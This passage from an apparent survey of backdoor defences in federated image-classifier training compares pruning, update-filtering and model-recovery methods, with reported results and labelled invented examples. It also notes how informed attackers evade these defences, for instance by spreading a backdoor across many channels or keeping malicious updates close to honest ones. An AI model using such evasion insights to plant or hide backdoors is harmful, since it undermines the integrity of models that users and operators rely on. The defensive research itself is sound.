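where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these norms within the layer, and *u* is the only setting. The rule resembles the last step of the federated procedure of Wu and colleagues, which zeroes individual weights far from the layer's mean. CLP removes whole channels, and only those at the upper end. It took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

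Zheng and colleagues checked the idea by adding the trigger to test images and measuring how much each channel's output changed. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. With *u* = 3 on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% while lowering accuracy by 0.7 points. With *u* = 5 on Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced the ASR from 97.5% to 1.9% while lowering accuracy by 1.0 point.

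The rule also limits how much CLP can remove. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fraction 1/(1 + *u*²) of any set of numbers can lie more than *u* standard deviations above the mean. For *u* = 3 that is 10% of a layer's channels, and for *u* = 5 it is under 4%. By contrast, Liu and colleagues, pruning by dormancy, had to remove most of a layer. The limit protects clean accuracy, but a backdoor spread across enough channels would survive. If 60 of a layer's 512 channels had equally high norms and the other 452 had equally low ones, the 60 would raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Each would then be only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so CLP with *u* = 3 would prune none of them.

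A server without data can't measure how a given *u* affects accuracy, so it has to use a value that worked elsewhere. But the best value varies. For VGG-16 it was about 9, which didn't work on the other network designs. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 for general use, though they used 5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents RNP, a three-step method that finds the backdoor by first damaging everything else the model has learned.

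1. **Unlearning.** The defender trains the network on a few clean images in reverse, raising the loss instead of lowering it, until accuracy on them is no better than guessing. This mostly destroys what the network knew about clean images and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The damaged network tends to assign the attacker's class to every clean image, which tells the defender which class the attacker chose.
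2. **Recovery.** The defender freezes the damaged weights, gives each filter a mask between 0 and 1, and adjusts the masks to lower the loss on the same clean images.
3. **Pruning.** The defender returns to the original network and removes the filters whose masks ended at or below a threshold.

Masks start at 1 and can't exceed it, so recovery can only turn filters down. When the network misclassifies clean images as the attacker's class, turning down the filters responsible is a good way to reduce the loss. Li and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, in which the network reuses the backdoor's neurons to make up for the clean features it has lost, and this lowers those filters' masks.

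They tested whether the first two steps are both necessary. Against BadNets, recovery without unlearning left the ASR at 100%. Unlearning without recovery removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy from 93.4% to 40.5%.

The next table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and ASR second. Every method used the same 500 clean images. The "dynamic" attack uses a different trigger for each image, and the feature-collision attack makes the backdoor's internal features match clean ones.

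| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.4% / 100% | 88.2% / 15.1% | 91.6% / 0.5% | 92.2% / 0.2% |
| Dynamic | 91.4% / 100% | 83.3% / 41.7% | 89.7% / 9.2% | 90.2% / 15.2% |
| Feature collision | 94.7% / 100% | 87.6% / 98.5% | 82.0% / 74.8% | 90.9% / 1.8% |
| Average of 12 attacks | 93.5% / 96.3% | 85.8% / 56.5% | 90.6% / 14.3% | 92.2% / 5.0% |

Comparisons like this tend to favour the method the researchers propose. All three teams tested ANP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 500 clean images and the same type of attack, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels. ANP left an ASR of 4.0% for Wu and Wang, 11.8% for Zheng and colleagues and 15.2% for Li and colleagues. Differences in how the teams trained the backdoored models may explain some of this variation, but it's still a reason not to read much into small gaps between methods.

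RNP works much less well when the attacker poisons few examples. Pruning left BadNets models with 92.2% clean accuracy when 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, 84.8% when 500 were, and 56.3% when 250 were. Fine-tuning raised the last figure to 77.3%. Li and colleagues suspect that a backdoor learned from few examples is harder to separate from clean neurons. ANP had the same problem more severely, while CLP kept accuracy above 90% at poisoning rates as low as 1%. This matters for federated learning because a few malicious clients may hold only a small share of the training examples.

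More clean data can make RNP worse, too. When Li and colleagues increased the clean set from 500 images to 5,000, accuracy under two of the attacks dropped below 30%. RNP also reduced accuracy by about 8 to 12 points on EfficientNet, a compact network with few neurons to spare. The unsuccessful RNP runs in the *TARE* audit failed in the same way.

Li and colleagues also tested RNP against two informed attackers. One trained the backdoored network to copy the neuron activations of a clean network, and RNP reduced its ASR to 13.2%. The other perturbed the neurons that RNP had identified and then fine-tuned the network. RNP reduced this network's ASR from 73.4% to 18.1%, while ANP reduced it only to 54.0%.

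### Where to stop

In RNP, the defender raises the pruning threshold in steps, pruning a few more filters and measuring accuracy on clean images each time, until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. Li and colleagues accepted a loss of about 2 points in most of their experiments.

The figures in the following table are invented. They show a search on a model with 92.0% clean accuracy.

| Threshold | Channels pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
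|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.0% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 91.8% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 91.5% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 22 | 91.0% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 90.3% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 41 | 89.4% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 86.1% | 1% |

A defender who will accept a 2-point loss of accuracy has to stay at or above 90.0%. The threshold of 0.6 breaks that limit, so the defender chooses 0.5 and deploys a model in which the trigger still works on a third of attempts. Someone who could see the last column would choose 0.6, because it removes almost all of the remaining backdoor and lowers accuracy by only another 0.9 points. They would stop there, since 0.7 lowers accuracy by a further 3.3 points and ASR by only 2. The defender can't tell that 0.6 is the better choice, because the accuracy column looks much the same on either side of 0.5.

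Real searches can be even more abrupt. Li and colleagues report one for BadNets on ResNet-18, where clean accuracy started at 93.4%. At a threshold of 0.65, RNP had pruned 23 neurons, clean accuracy was 92.8% and the ASR was 81%. At 0.7, it had pruned 41 neurons, clean accuracy was 92.2% and the ASR was 0.2%. A defender who let accuracy fall by up to 2 points would have removed the backdoor, but a 1-point limit would have left it mostly working. On a test set of 500 images, the difference in accuracy between the two thresholds would be about three images.

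A better ranking makes the choice easier because pruning then removes the backdoor's neurons well before the useful ones. Zheng and colleagues judge how safely a defender can choose *u* by the gap between the point where the ASR collapses and the point where accuracy starts to fall. For one attack, any *u* between 3 and 5 worked about equally well. The gap was much narrower for the attack with correctly labelled poison, and the defender doesn't know which attack is present.

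### Reversing updates instead of zeroing weights

*FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) again uses dormancy as the signal, but the server reverses all the changes that training made to a dormant neuron's weights instead of zeroing the weights.

The server saves the initial weights $W_0$ of the first fully connected layer, the layer that follows the convolutional ones, before training begins. When training ends with weights *W*, it computes the total change Δ*W* = *W* − $W_0$. It then runs a small set of clean images through the model and records the average value of each input to the layer. For every input *i* whose average is at or below a threshold λ, the server replaces the weights attached to it with

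$$w_i^{*}=w_{0,i}-\Delta w_i$$

All other weights stay as they were. An example with invented numbers shows why this might work better than pruning. One connection runs from a dormant input to a neuron that supports the attacker's class. Training raised the connection's weight from 0.02 to 0.30, a change of 0.28. When the trigger is present, the input has a value of 5, so the connection contributes 1.50 to the neuron. Another connection, which the defence has missed, contributes a further 1.00.

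| Treatment | Weight | Contribution with the trigger | Total with the missed connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Pruning | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reversal | −0.26 | −1.30 | −0.30 |

After pruning, the trigger still activates the neuron through the missed connection. Reversal makes the trigger push the neuron in the opposite direction strongly enough to cancel that connection's effect. On clean images the input is close to zero, so neither method changes much.

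But reversal does more harm than pruning when the server picks the wrong neuron. If classifying some clean images correctly depends on this input, and its value for those images is 1, pruning changes the connection's contribution by 0.30 and reversal changes it by 0.56.

To choose λ, the server starts just above the lowest average input and raises λ by 0.0001 at a time. Each time, it reverses the updates for all inputs up to the new threshold and measures accuracy on the clean images. It stops when accuracy has fallen by a tolerance ρ, which Ding and colleagues set at no more than 3.5 points. The server then rescales the layer to restore the overall size of its weights. The algorithm keeps the first model that reaches the tolerance rather than the last one within it, so the final drop in accuracy can slightly exceed ρ.

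FLAIN needs only the model's initial and final weights from training, so the server doesn't have to see any individual client's update. The server also needs its own clean images. Ding and colleagues used 20 per class for MNIST and 60 per class for CIFAR-10, and found that more images added little. MNIST has 10 classes, so the server tests on 200 images, and a tolerance of 3.5 points corresponds to seven of them.

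The table compares FLAIN with pruning in the same layer. Four of ten clients were malicious, 30% of those clients' data was poisoned, and the attackers wanted images of class 0 classified as class 5, 6 or 7. The ASR is averaged over these three targets. EMNIST is a larger set of handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset | Pruning, even data | FLAIN, even data | Pruning, non-IID data | FLAIN, non-IID data |
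|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| EMNIST | 0.1% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.5% | 0.2% | 67.2% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 0.1% | 86.7% | 1.8% |

Pruning was almost as good as FLAIN on the two handwriting datasets. It was unreliable on the clothing pictures and mostly failed on CIFAR-10, where its ASR with even data ranged from 14.5% to 84.1% depending on the target. The decline from even to non-IID data isn't due only to the data, because the attackers also switched from a single full trigger to one split among the malicious clients.

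FLAIN had a lower ASR than pruning and also kept more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, average accuracy was 83.7% after FLAIN, 83.0% after pruning and 85.1% without a defence. (Ding and colleagues report a loss of 0.6% for FLAIN in this setting, but their table shows an average loss of 1.4 points.) With non-IID data and class 5 as the target, accuracy was 75.1% after FLAIN, 73.2% after pruning and 77.7% without a defence.

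The pruning baseline is only part of Wu and colleagues' procedure, though, which also zeroes extreme weights. Ding and colleagues moved pruning from the last convolutional layer to the fully connected one so that both methods would act on the same neurons. This is a fair way to compare reversing with zeroing, but it doesn't show that FLAIN beats the full procedure.

Like RNP, FLAIN lowers accuracy more when the poisoning is lighter. In a test with 20 clients, 30% of them malicious, Ding and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data on the malicious clients. At 60%, FLAIN reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 1.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. At 20%, the ASR was 3.1% and accuracy fell by 5.0 points. FLAIN also kept the ASR near zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when half the clients were malicious. Ding and colleagues did not test an informed attacker, who could try to evade FLAIN in the same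 way as ordinary pruning.

### Pruning combined with other defences

Several recent federated defences combine neuron-level measurements with other tools. *A4FL* (Saeed-Uz-Zaman, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training, in which the model trains on deliberately difficult examples, some with an obvious trigger and others with a similar but not identical one. It then prunes neurons that appear compromised. It also tests the variance of client updates and the cosine similarity between them (whether they point in the same direction), and excludes updates that look malicious.

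Saeed-Uz-Zaman and colleagues claim that A4FL resists sophisticated backdoors much better while preserving accuracy. But A4FL filters updates as well as pruning neurons, so it loses the advantages that pruning has over discarding updates. If the combined method does well, it's also hard to tell how much pruning contributed.

*MARS* uses neuron scores at an earlier stage, to detect malicious clients rather than to prune. It gives every neuron in a client's model a "backdoor energy", meant to indicate how malicious the neuron is, then groups the clients' models by their highest values to identify the backdoored ones. *DeTrigger* (2024) does prune, but it first identifies the trigger so that it can target the weights the trigger activates.

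Other methods avoid deleting neurons. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) argues that neurons sensitive to a backdoor often also encode legitimate features, so removing them harms normal performance. Instead, clients jointly train a generator that produces inputs resembling triggered ones. After training, the server feeds these inputs to the model to expose abnormal activations, then makes the model unlearn the backdoor. *APR-FL* (2025) replaces parameters adaptively and keeps all legitimate updates in the average. It reports outperforming other methods, but its backdoor accuracy on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data was still 31.5%.

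*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with centrally trained models. It retrains the neurons that are not critical to the model's ordinary task, to break the link between trigger and backdoor, and uses a second network to maintain accuracy and stop the backdoor from returning.

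## Discarding suspicious updates before they are averaged

A server that prunes has to find a backdoor already in the model without being able to measure the attack success rate (ASR). Discarding every malicious update before averaging keeps the backdoor out, so the server needs no clean images to rank neurons and no limit on accuracy loss to decide when to stop pruning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* that excluding the attackers' updates solves the core of the problem and leaves normal performance almost unchanged. Because the filter runs in every round, it could also prevent the relapse that Wu and colleagues saw when malicious clients took part in fine-tuning.

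All this depends on the server seeing each update, which secure aggregation prevents, and telling the malicious ones from the honest ones.

### Krum

Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way "Byzantine". Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a weighted sum of updates can't withstand even one such participant. A malicious client that knows the other updates can choose its own to make the sum equal any value. Model replacement is a practical version of this attack.

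Their alternative, Krum, selects a single update that lies close to most of the others. Suppose there are *n* clients and at most *f* of them are malicious. For each update $\Delta_i$, the server measures the squared distance to every other update and adds up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2$$

Krum scores each update $i$ by its distances to its nearest neighbours, the set $N_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the whole change to the model for that round. The score ignores distant updates because a few malicious clients could otherwise use extreme values to move the centre of the group towards an accomplice's update.

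In the following example, five clients send an update to one weight and *f* is 1, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours.

| Client | Update | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B, honest | 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| C, honest | 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| D, honest with unusual data | 2.0 | 0.64 + 1.00 | 1.64 |
| E, malicious | 6.0 | 16.00 + 23.04 | 39.04 |

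A plain average would change the weight by 2.22. Krum chooses B and changes it by 1.0, but discards what A, C and D learned. Multi-Krum discards less. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slightly modified form of it, in which the server averages the *q* updates with the lowest scores. With *q* = 3, the weight changes by 1.03, and D is still left out along with E.

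Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if 2*f* + 2 < *n* and the honest updates are sufficiently alike. They assume that every honest client draws its update from the same distribution, centred on the true gradient *g*, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If *r* is the typical distance between an honest update and *g*, they require

$$r\,\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}<\|g\|$$

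With 100 clients and 20 attackers, the square root is about 36, so the proof covers only cases where honest updates typically differ from the true gradient by less than 3% of its length. The proof doesn't apply to clients with non-IID data, because it assumes that all clients share a distribution. Even where the proof applies, convergence doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a backdoored model can still perform its ordinary task well.

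Practitioners often preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, although for years no one had proved a bound on its error in estimating the average of the honest updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds are never worse than Krum's, and are better in realistic conditions. However, even a small error in the average can carry a backdoor.

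### Limiting single weights with the median or trimmed mean

Krum keeps or drops each client's update whole, but two other common rules treat every weight separately. For each weight, the median rule takes the middle value among the clients, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example above, the median is 1.2. The trimmed mean, with one value dropped at each end, is (1.0 + 1.2 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.4. Neither rule identifies any client as malicious, and a client whose value is ignored for one weight may determine the result for another.

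Krum and the median give different results when bad values are scattered across clients. Suppose the correct change is 1 for each of five weights, and each of five clients sends 100 for a different weight and 1 for the rest. Krum returns one client's update unchanged, so its result must include a 100. The median, taken separately for each weight, is 1 for all five. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that any rule that returns one client's update unchanged fails in this situation.

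Handling each weight separately doesn't protect clients with unusual data, though. Suppose three of ten clients have images of the digit 7, and their training raises a certain weight by 0.6, while the other seven leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.18, but the median change is zero. If this happens in every round, the model never gets that adjustment, even when there is no attacker.

### FLAME: grouping by direction, then clipping and noise

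Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed a defence on the assumption that some malicious updates will get past any filter. The server begins by measuring the angle between every pair of clients' models, using the cosine distance

$$c_{ij}=1-\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

where $W_i$ is the list of weights in client *i*'s trained model. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for a dense group. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, but Nguyen and colleagues require a group to contain more than half the clients. The server discards every client outside it. Earlier filters split the clients into two groups and always removed the smaller one, so they could remove many honest clients when there was no attack.

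The server next limits how far any remaining client can move the model. It computes the length $e_i$ of every client's update, including the discarded ones, and takes the median *S* of these lengths. It multiplies each remaining update by

$$\min(1,\;S/e_i)$$

If *S* is 2, an update of length 20 shrinks to a tenth of its size, and an update of length 1.5 stays the same. As long as most clients are honest, attackers can't push *S* beyond the range of honest lengths. Finally, the server averages the resulting updates and adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation proportional to *S*. This kind of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's contribution to a result. Nguyen and colleagues argue formally that enough noise removes a backdoor, but parts of the argument hold only for linear models, and they rely on experiments for deep networks.

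One of these experiments shows the benefit of combining the steps. The model detected intrusions in traffic from household devices, and 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. With noise alone, the server needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to stop the backdoor completely, and clean accuracy fell to 54.2%. When the server filtered and clipped the updates first, a standard deviation of 0.01 stopped the backdoor and clean accuracy was 100%.

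On CIFAR-10, FLAME lowered the success rate of an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues from 81.9% to zero. Clean accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack. With Krum, the same attack succeeded every time and clean accuracy fell to 56.7%. The median stopped the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 50.1%. FLAME reduced clean accuracy more against an attack based on rare images, from 84.3% to 79.3%, while lowering that attack's success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%.

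Nguyen and colleagues also made the CIFAR-10 data increasingly uneven across clients, until each client had images from only one class. The filter stopped detecting the malicious models, yet the ASR stayed at zero and clean accuracy was still 91.0%. Clipping and noise must have kept the ASR at zero in those runs, so the results are evidence for FLAME as a whole but not for discarding updates.

### FLDetector: comparing each client with its own past

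Krum and FLAME compare each client's update with the others from the same round. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) instead checks whether a client's updates are consistent over time. In each round, the server predicts a client's update from that client's previous one, corrected for how the shared model has changed since then. The server averages the distance between the predicted and received updates over several rounds to give each client a suspicion score. It then groups the clients by score with the k-means algorithm and treats the group with the higher scores as malicious.

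This is a promising way to protect honest clients with unusual data. If a phone's owner photographs only birds, its updates will differ from other phones' updates, but they may differ in much the same way each time and therefore be predictable.

FLDetector needs several rounds of evidence before it can flag a client, so it doesn't keep the backdoor out from the start. The server then removes the flagged clients and restarts training, so the method combines detection with training from scratch.

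### Several distance measures together

An attacker can keep its update from standing out by one measure, such as length, while it still stands out by another. Huang and colleagues therefore use three. For each client's model $w_i$ and the current shared model $w_0$, the server computes

- the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all the weights;
- the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line length of the change;
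- the cosine similarity between $w_i$ and $w_0$.

For each measure, it adds up the differences between this client's value and everyone else's. That gives every client three totals, which form a vector $x'$. The server combines them into one score,

$$\delta=\sqrt{x'^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}x'}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the totals in that round. Dividing by Σ puts the three measures on a common scale and avoids counting the same information twice when two of them rise and fall together. The server discards a fixed fraction of the clients, those with the highest scores, and averages the rest. It therefore discards someone in every round, even when all the clients are honest.

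Using Manhattan distance alongside Euclidean distance shows how concentrated a change is. Changing one weight by 4 and changing sixteen weights by 1 both give a Euclidean length of 4, but the Manhattan lengths are 4 and 16. This is a better reason to use Manhattan distance than the mathematical one Huang and colleagues give. They show that in a space with many dimensions, the gap between the farthest and nearest points grows faster for Manhattan than for Euclidean distance. But Manhattan distances grow faster by the same factor, so the relative gap is no better, and dividing by Σ removes any advantage of scale.

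Experiments by Huang and colleagues support combining Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. In the hardest attack they tried, "edge-case PGD", the attackers poison rare examples that honest clients are unlikely to have and limit the size of their updates. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the attacker's answer. On CIFAR-10 it was 55.1% with no defence and 3.06% with all three measures. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 87.1% to 86.9%. Each measure alone left backdoor accuracy above 54%. Manhattan distance and cosine similarity together reduced it to 6.6%, but Euclidean distance and cosine similarity left it at 63.8%.

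In the same test, FLAME cut backdoor accuracy to 5.1% but also lowered clean accuracy to 81.4%. The multi-metric filter did less well against a distributed attack in which 40% of each round's participants were malicious, reducing backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.4% to 9.98%. Every defence tested failed once half the clients were malicious.

### When an honest client looks suspicious

The main objection to discarding suspicious updates is that an honest client with unusual data can look like an attacker. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of the malicious clients and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones would discard updates from 18 malicious clients and 8 honest ones.

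| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Discarded | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Averaged | 2 | 72 | 74 |

The malicious share of the average falls from 20% to 2.7%, but two attackers remain, and they may be able to implant the backdoor on their own if they enlarge their updates. If the filter's errors were independent, the chance of catching all 20 attackers in a single round would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

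The eight honest clients make up nearly a third of those discarded. With non-IID data, the filter is likely to discard the same honest clients repeatedly because their data are different. Losing eight clients at random would do little harm, because the other 72 would have similar data and the filter would discard different clients in the next round.

Suppose 80 honest clients have 100 images each, and the 8,000 images are spread evenly over ten classes, one of which is trucks. The eight flagged clients hold 640 of the 800 truck images. Discarding these clients removes 10% of the honest data but 80% of the truck images. Trucks then make up 160 of the remaining 7,200 images, or 2.2%, down from 10%. If the model's accuracy on trucks falls from 90% to 40% and stays at 90% on the other nine classes, its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 85%. Someone who checks only overall accuracy would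 see a small drop and could miss that the model is wrong about most trucks, which make up most of the discarded clients' images.

Discarding updates can reduce accuracy even without an attack. In *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that with no malicious clients present, Krum was much less accurate than ordinary averaging, which they attributed to the number of clients it excludes. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), existing detection methods often flag honest clients as malicious, especially when some attackers want to insert a backdoor and others want to damage the model.

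### How the filters did in a 2025 retest

Ding, Yang and Huang, who also developed FLAIN, tested many of these defences on the same tasks in *FedDLAD* (2025). There were 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and half the clients took part in each round. The attackers wanted the model to assign images of one class to another. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and ASR second. A smaller α means the data is spread less evenly across clients.

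| Defence | Even data | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 80.2% / 86.6% | 78.3% / 84.6% | 77.8% / 85.4% |
| Krum | 69.5% / 1.1% | 44.9% / 0.6% | 45.6% / 2.1% |
| Median | 80.1% / 85.1% | 76.7% / 76.4% | 77.1% / 81.6% |
| FLAME | 77.2% / 0.9% | 72.4% / 16.0% | 72.8% / 78.3% |
| Multi-metric filter | 78.8% / 5.0% | 75.1% / 29.6% | 72.1% / 78.6% |
| FedDLAD | 79.3% / 3.3% | 75.1% / 3.8% | 74.6% / 2.5% |

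FLAME and the multi-metric filter worked well when data was spread evenly across clients, but they had almost no effect at α = 0.5, the value Dao and colleagues chose as typical of the literature. They also lowered clean accuracy by about five points at that setting. Krum kept the backdoor out, but its model learned from only one client per round and, on such uneven data, was right less than half the time.

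At α = 0.5, the multi-metric filter held the attack success rate to 0.9% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the rate was 66.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A filter that has only been shown to work on handwritten digits may therefore fail on photographs.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Huang and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10, the same type of network (VGG-9) and α = 0.5. They found low backdoor accuracy under their hardest attack for every α from 0.2 to 1. The two teams used different attacks, and the result may also depend on what fraction of clients the server discards. Ding and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they name the attack used for the even-data results but not for the others, so the columns may differ in more than the data. Still, a server can't rely on this defence without testing it on its own task, because the ASR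 can be 3% or 79% under nominally similar conditions.

### Weighting, clustering and waiting

Supporters of filtering have three main replies to the problem of unusual honest clients.

One option is to give a suspicious client's update less weight instead of discarding it. In the 100-client example, if the server gives all 26 flagged clients half weight, the eight honest ones regain some influence, but so do the 18 attackers, and the malicious share of the average rises from 2.7% to 12.6%. Partial weights help only if the server has other evidence to distinguish the honest flagged clients from the attackers.

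FedDLAD looks for such evidence in the direction of the updates. It first sorts clients into a trusted and an untrusted group, according to how well each client's model connects to its neighbours. Then it examines every weight separately. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the clients' updates to that weight lie, the server accepts values between

$$Q_1-\mu(Q_3-Q_1)\quad\text{and}\quad Q_3+\mu(Q_3-Q_1)$$

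and reverses the sign of any value outside. The setting μ controls how wide the range is. The average of the trusted updates becomes a reference, and the server "pardons" the untrusted updates that point most nearly in the same direction, giving more weight to those that are more similar.

Ding and colleagues measured what each step contributed on uneven data. After the sorting step alone, the ASR averaged 77.3% over three datasets, although the same step had brought it close to zero on even data. Correcting individual weights then lowered the average to under 4%, and the pardon raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points on average. So FedDLAD's success on uneven data comes mostly from correcting weights, which is closer to a trimmed mean than to discarding clients. Pardoning is also limited, because an honest client with very unusual data may send an update that points away from the reference.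 Such a client is the least likely to be pardoned, even though its data may be the most useful to the model.

Another response is to cluster more flexibly. FLAME's clustering adjusts to the number of attackers, but the results at α = 0.5 suggest that this isn't enough. FLAC, a method by Yuan and colleagues, clusters the clients twice, comparing their weights and the direction in which each client's model has moved over three rounds. The coarser clustering flags the group whose members are more alike, on the theory that attackers share a goal while honest clients each fit their own data. FLAME makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the large dense group is honest. Which assumption holds depends on the attack and the data.

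FLAC rejected attackers more than 90% of the times they appeared in tests on eight time-series datasets, such as heartbeats and pedestrian counts. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset, it kept accuracy at 88.4% under a label-flipping attack, compared with 44.2% without a defence and 89.2% without an attack. These results don't show whether FLAC would stop a backdoor, because Yuan and colleagues report only ordinary accuracy, not the attack success rate. The label-flipping attack also halved accuracy, which a backdoor should leave unchanged. On the heartbeat data, FLAC's accuracy was 88.0%, about three points below the figure without an attack. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its clipping step reduced the contributions of normal clients, and accuracy was 92.4% without that step.

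The last reply is to wait for more evidence before excluding anyone. Suppose the filter in the 100-client example excludes a client only after flagging it in at least seven of ten rounds. If its errors were independent from round to round, it would exclude 98.7% of the attackers and fewer than one in 100,000 honest clients. But if it flags the eight truck owners every round because of their trucks, waiting ten rounds won't keep them from being excluded.

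FLDetector is designed to avoid such repeated errors by comparing each client's updates with its earlier ones. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested it against several attacks and found that in many cases it could not identify the malicious clients accurately. The paper attributes this to non-IID data.

### Attackers who know the filter

Nguyen and colleagues tested an informed attacker who controlled 80 of 200 clients and made the malicious models harder to separate from honest ones. When they used FLAME's filter alone, the backdoor worked on every attempt. When they added clipping and noise, the ASR was zero. They explain that malicious updates have less effect when they stay close to honest ones, so a small amount of noise can cancel them. This is a reasonable defence of FLAME, but by that account the protection again comes from clipping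 and noise, which don't discard any updates.

Krum can leave a server worse off than no defence. When Huang and colleagues tested it against an attack that limits the size of malicious updates, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.7% with Krum and 14.4% with plain averaging. When Krum chooses a malicious update, no honest updates remain to dilute it. Huang and colleagues' own filter held backdoor accuracy to 0.6%. They assume an attacker with full knowledge of the filter, but the four attacks they tested all predate it, so none was designed to evade it. Ding and colleagues also did not test FedDLAD against an attacker who knew about it.

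A server can identify attackers more reliably after training than during it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* proposes FLForensics, which starts from an input that the finished model got wrong and uses records saved during training to identify the clients responsible. Its detection accuracy was at or near 100% in every experiment, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients. By then the backdoor is already in the model, so the server has to rebuild the model without the flagged clients. FedRecover is designed for this and can tolerate some errors in the list of flagged clients.

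## FedRecover: rebuilding the model from stored updates

Excluding a malicious client doesn't undo its earlier updates, so *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for federated models that classify road conditions, also tries to remove them from the model. Subtracting these updates from the final weights only approximates a model trained without the attacker. Each round starts from the model the last one produced, so the attacker's updates also changed the updates that honest clients sent in later rounds.

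Train-from-scratch avoids this problem by repeating the training, so Cao and colleagues use it as the reference for FedRecover. They want the rebuilt model to match the retrained model's test error (100% minus clean accuracy) and attack success rate (ASR), with much less work for the clients, which may be phones or small sensors.

### Why replaying the old updates fails

FedRecover requires the server to save every client's update and every version of the shared model during the original training. The server could then try to rebuild the model without contacting the clients, by reapplying the honest clients' saved updates to the initial weights. Cao and colleagues tested this and got models that did little better than random guessing.

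In an invented example of what goes wrong, the model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Four honest clients have data that favour a weight of 2, and a fifth client is malicious. In FedRecover, a client's update is the gradient of its loss, and the server multiplies the average gradient by a learning rate, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from the weight. An honest client's gradient at weight *w* is *w* − 2. The malicious client always sends −12, which pushes the weight up.

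| Round | Weight in the original training | Honest gradient (stored) | Weight in train-from-scratch | Weight in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 1.88 | −0.56 |

In the original training, the weight climbs towards 5. Once it passes 2, the honest clients' gradients become positive and push the weight back down, against the attacker's updates. The replay omits the attacker's updates, so the same gradients push the weight below zero, and it keeps falling for as long as the replay continues.

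### Correcting the stored updates

FedRecover adjusts each stored update for the difference between the model the client saw at the time and the model the server is now rebuilding. Let $\bar w_t$ be the original model in round *t*, $\bar g_t^i$ the update that client *i* computed on it, and $\hat w_t$ the recovered model in the same round. The update that the client would compute on the recovered model is

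$$g_t^i=\bar g_t^i+H_t^i\,(\hat w_t-\bar w_t)$$

$H_t^i$ is the average of the client's Hessian matrices along the straight line between the two models. A Hessian matrix describes how much each entry of the gradient changes when each weight changes. Using the average makes the formula exact as long as the gradient changes smoothly.

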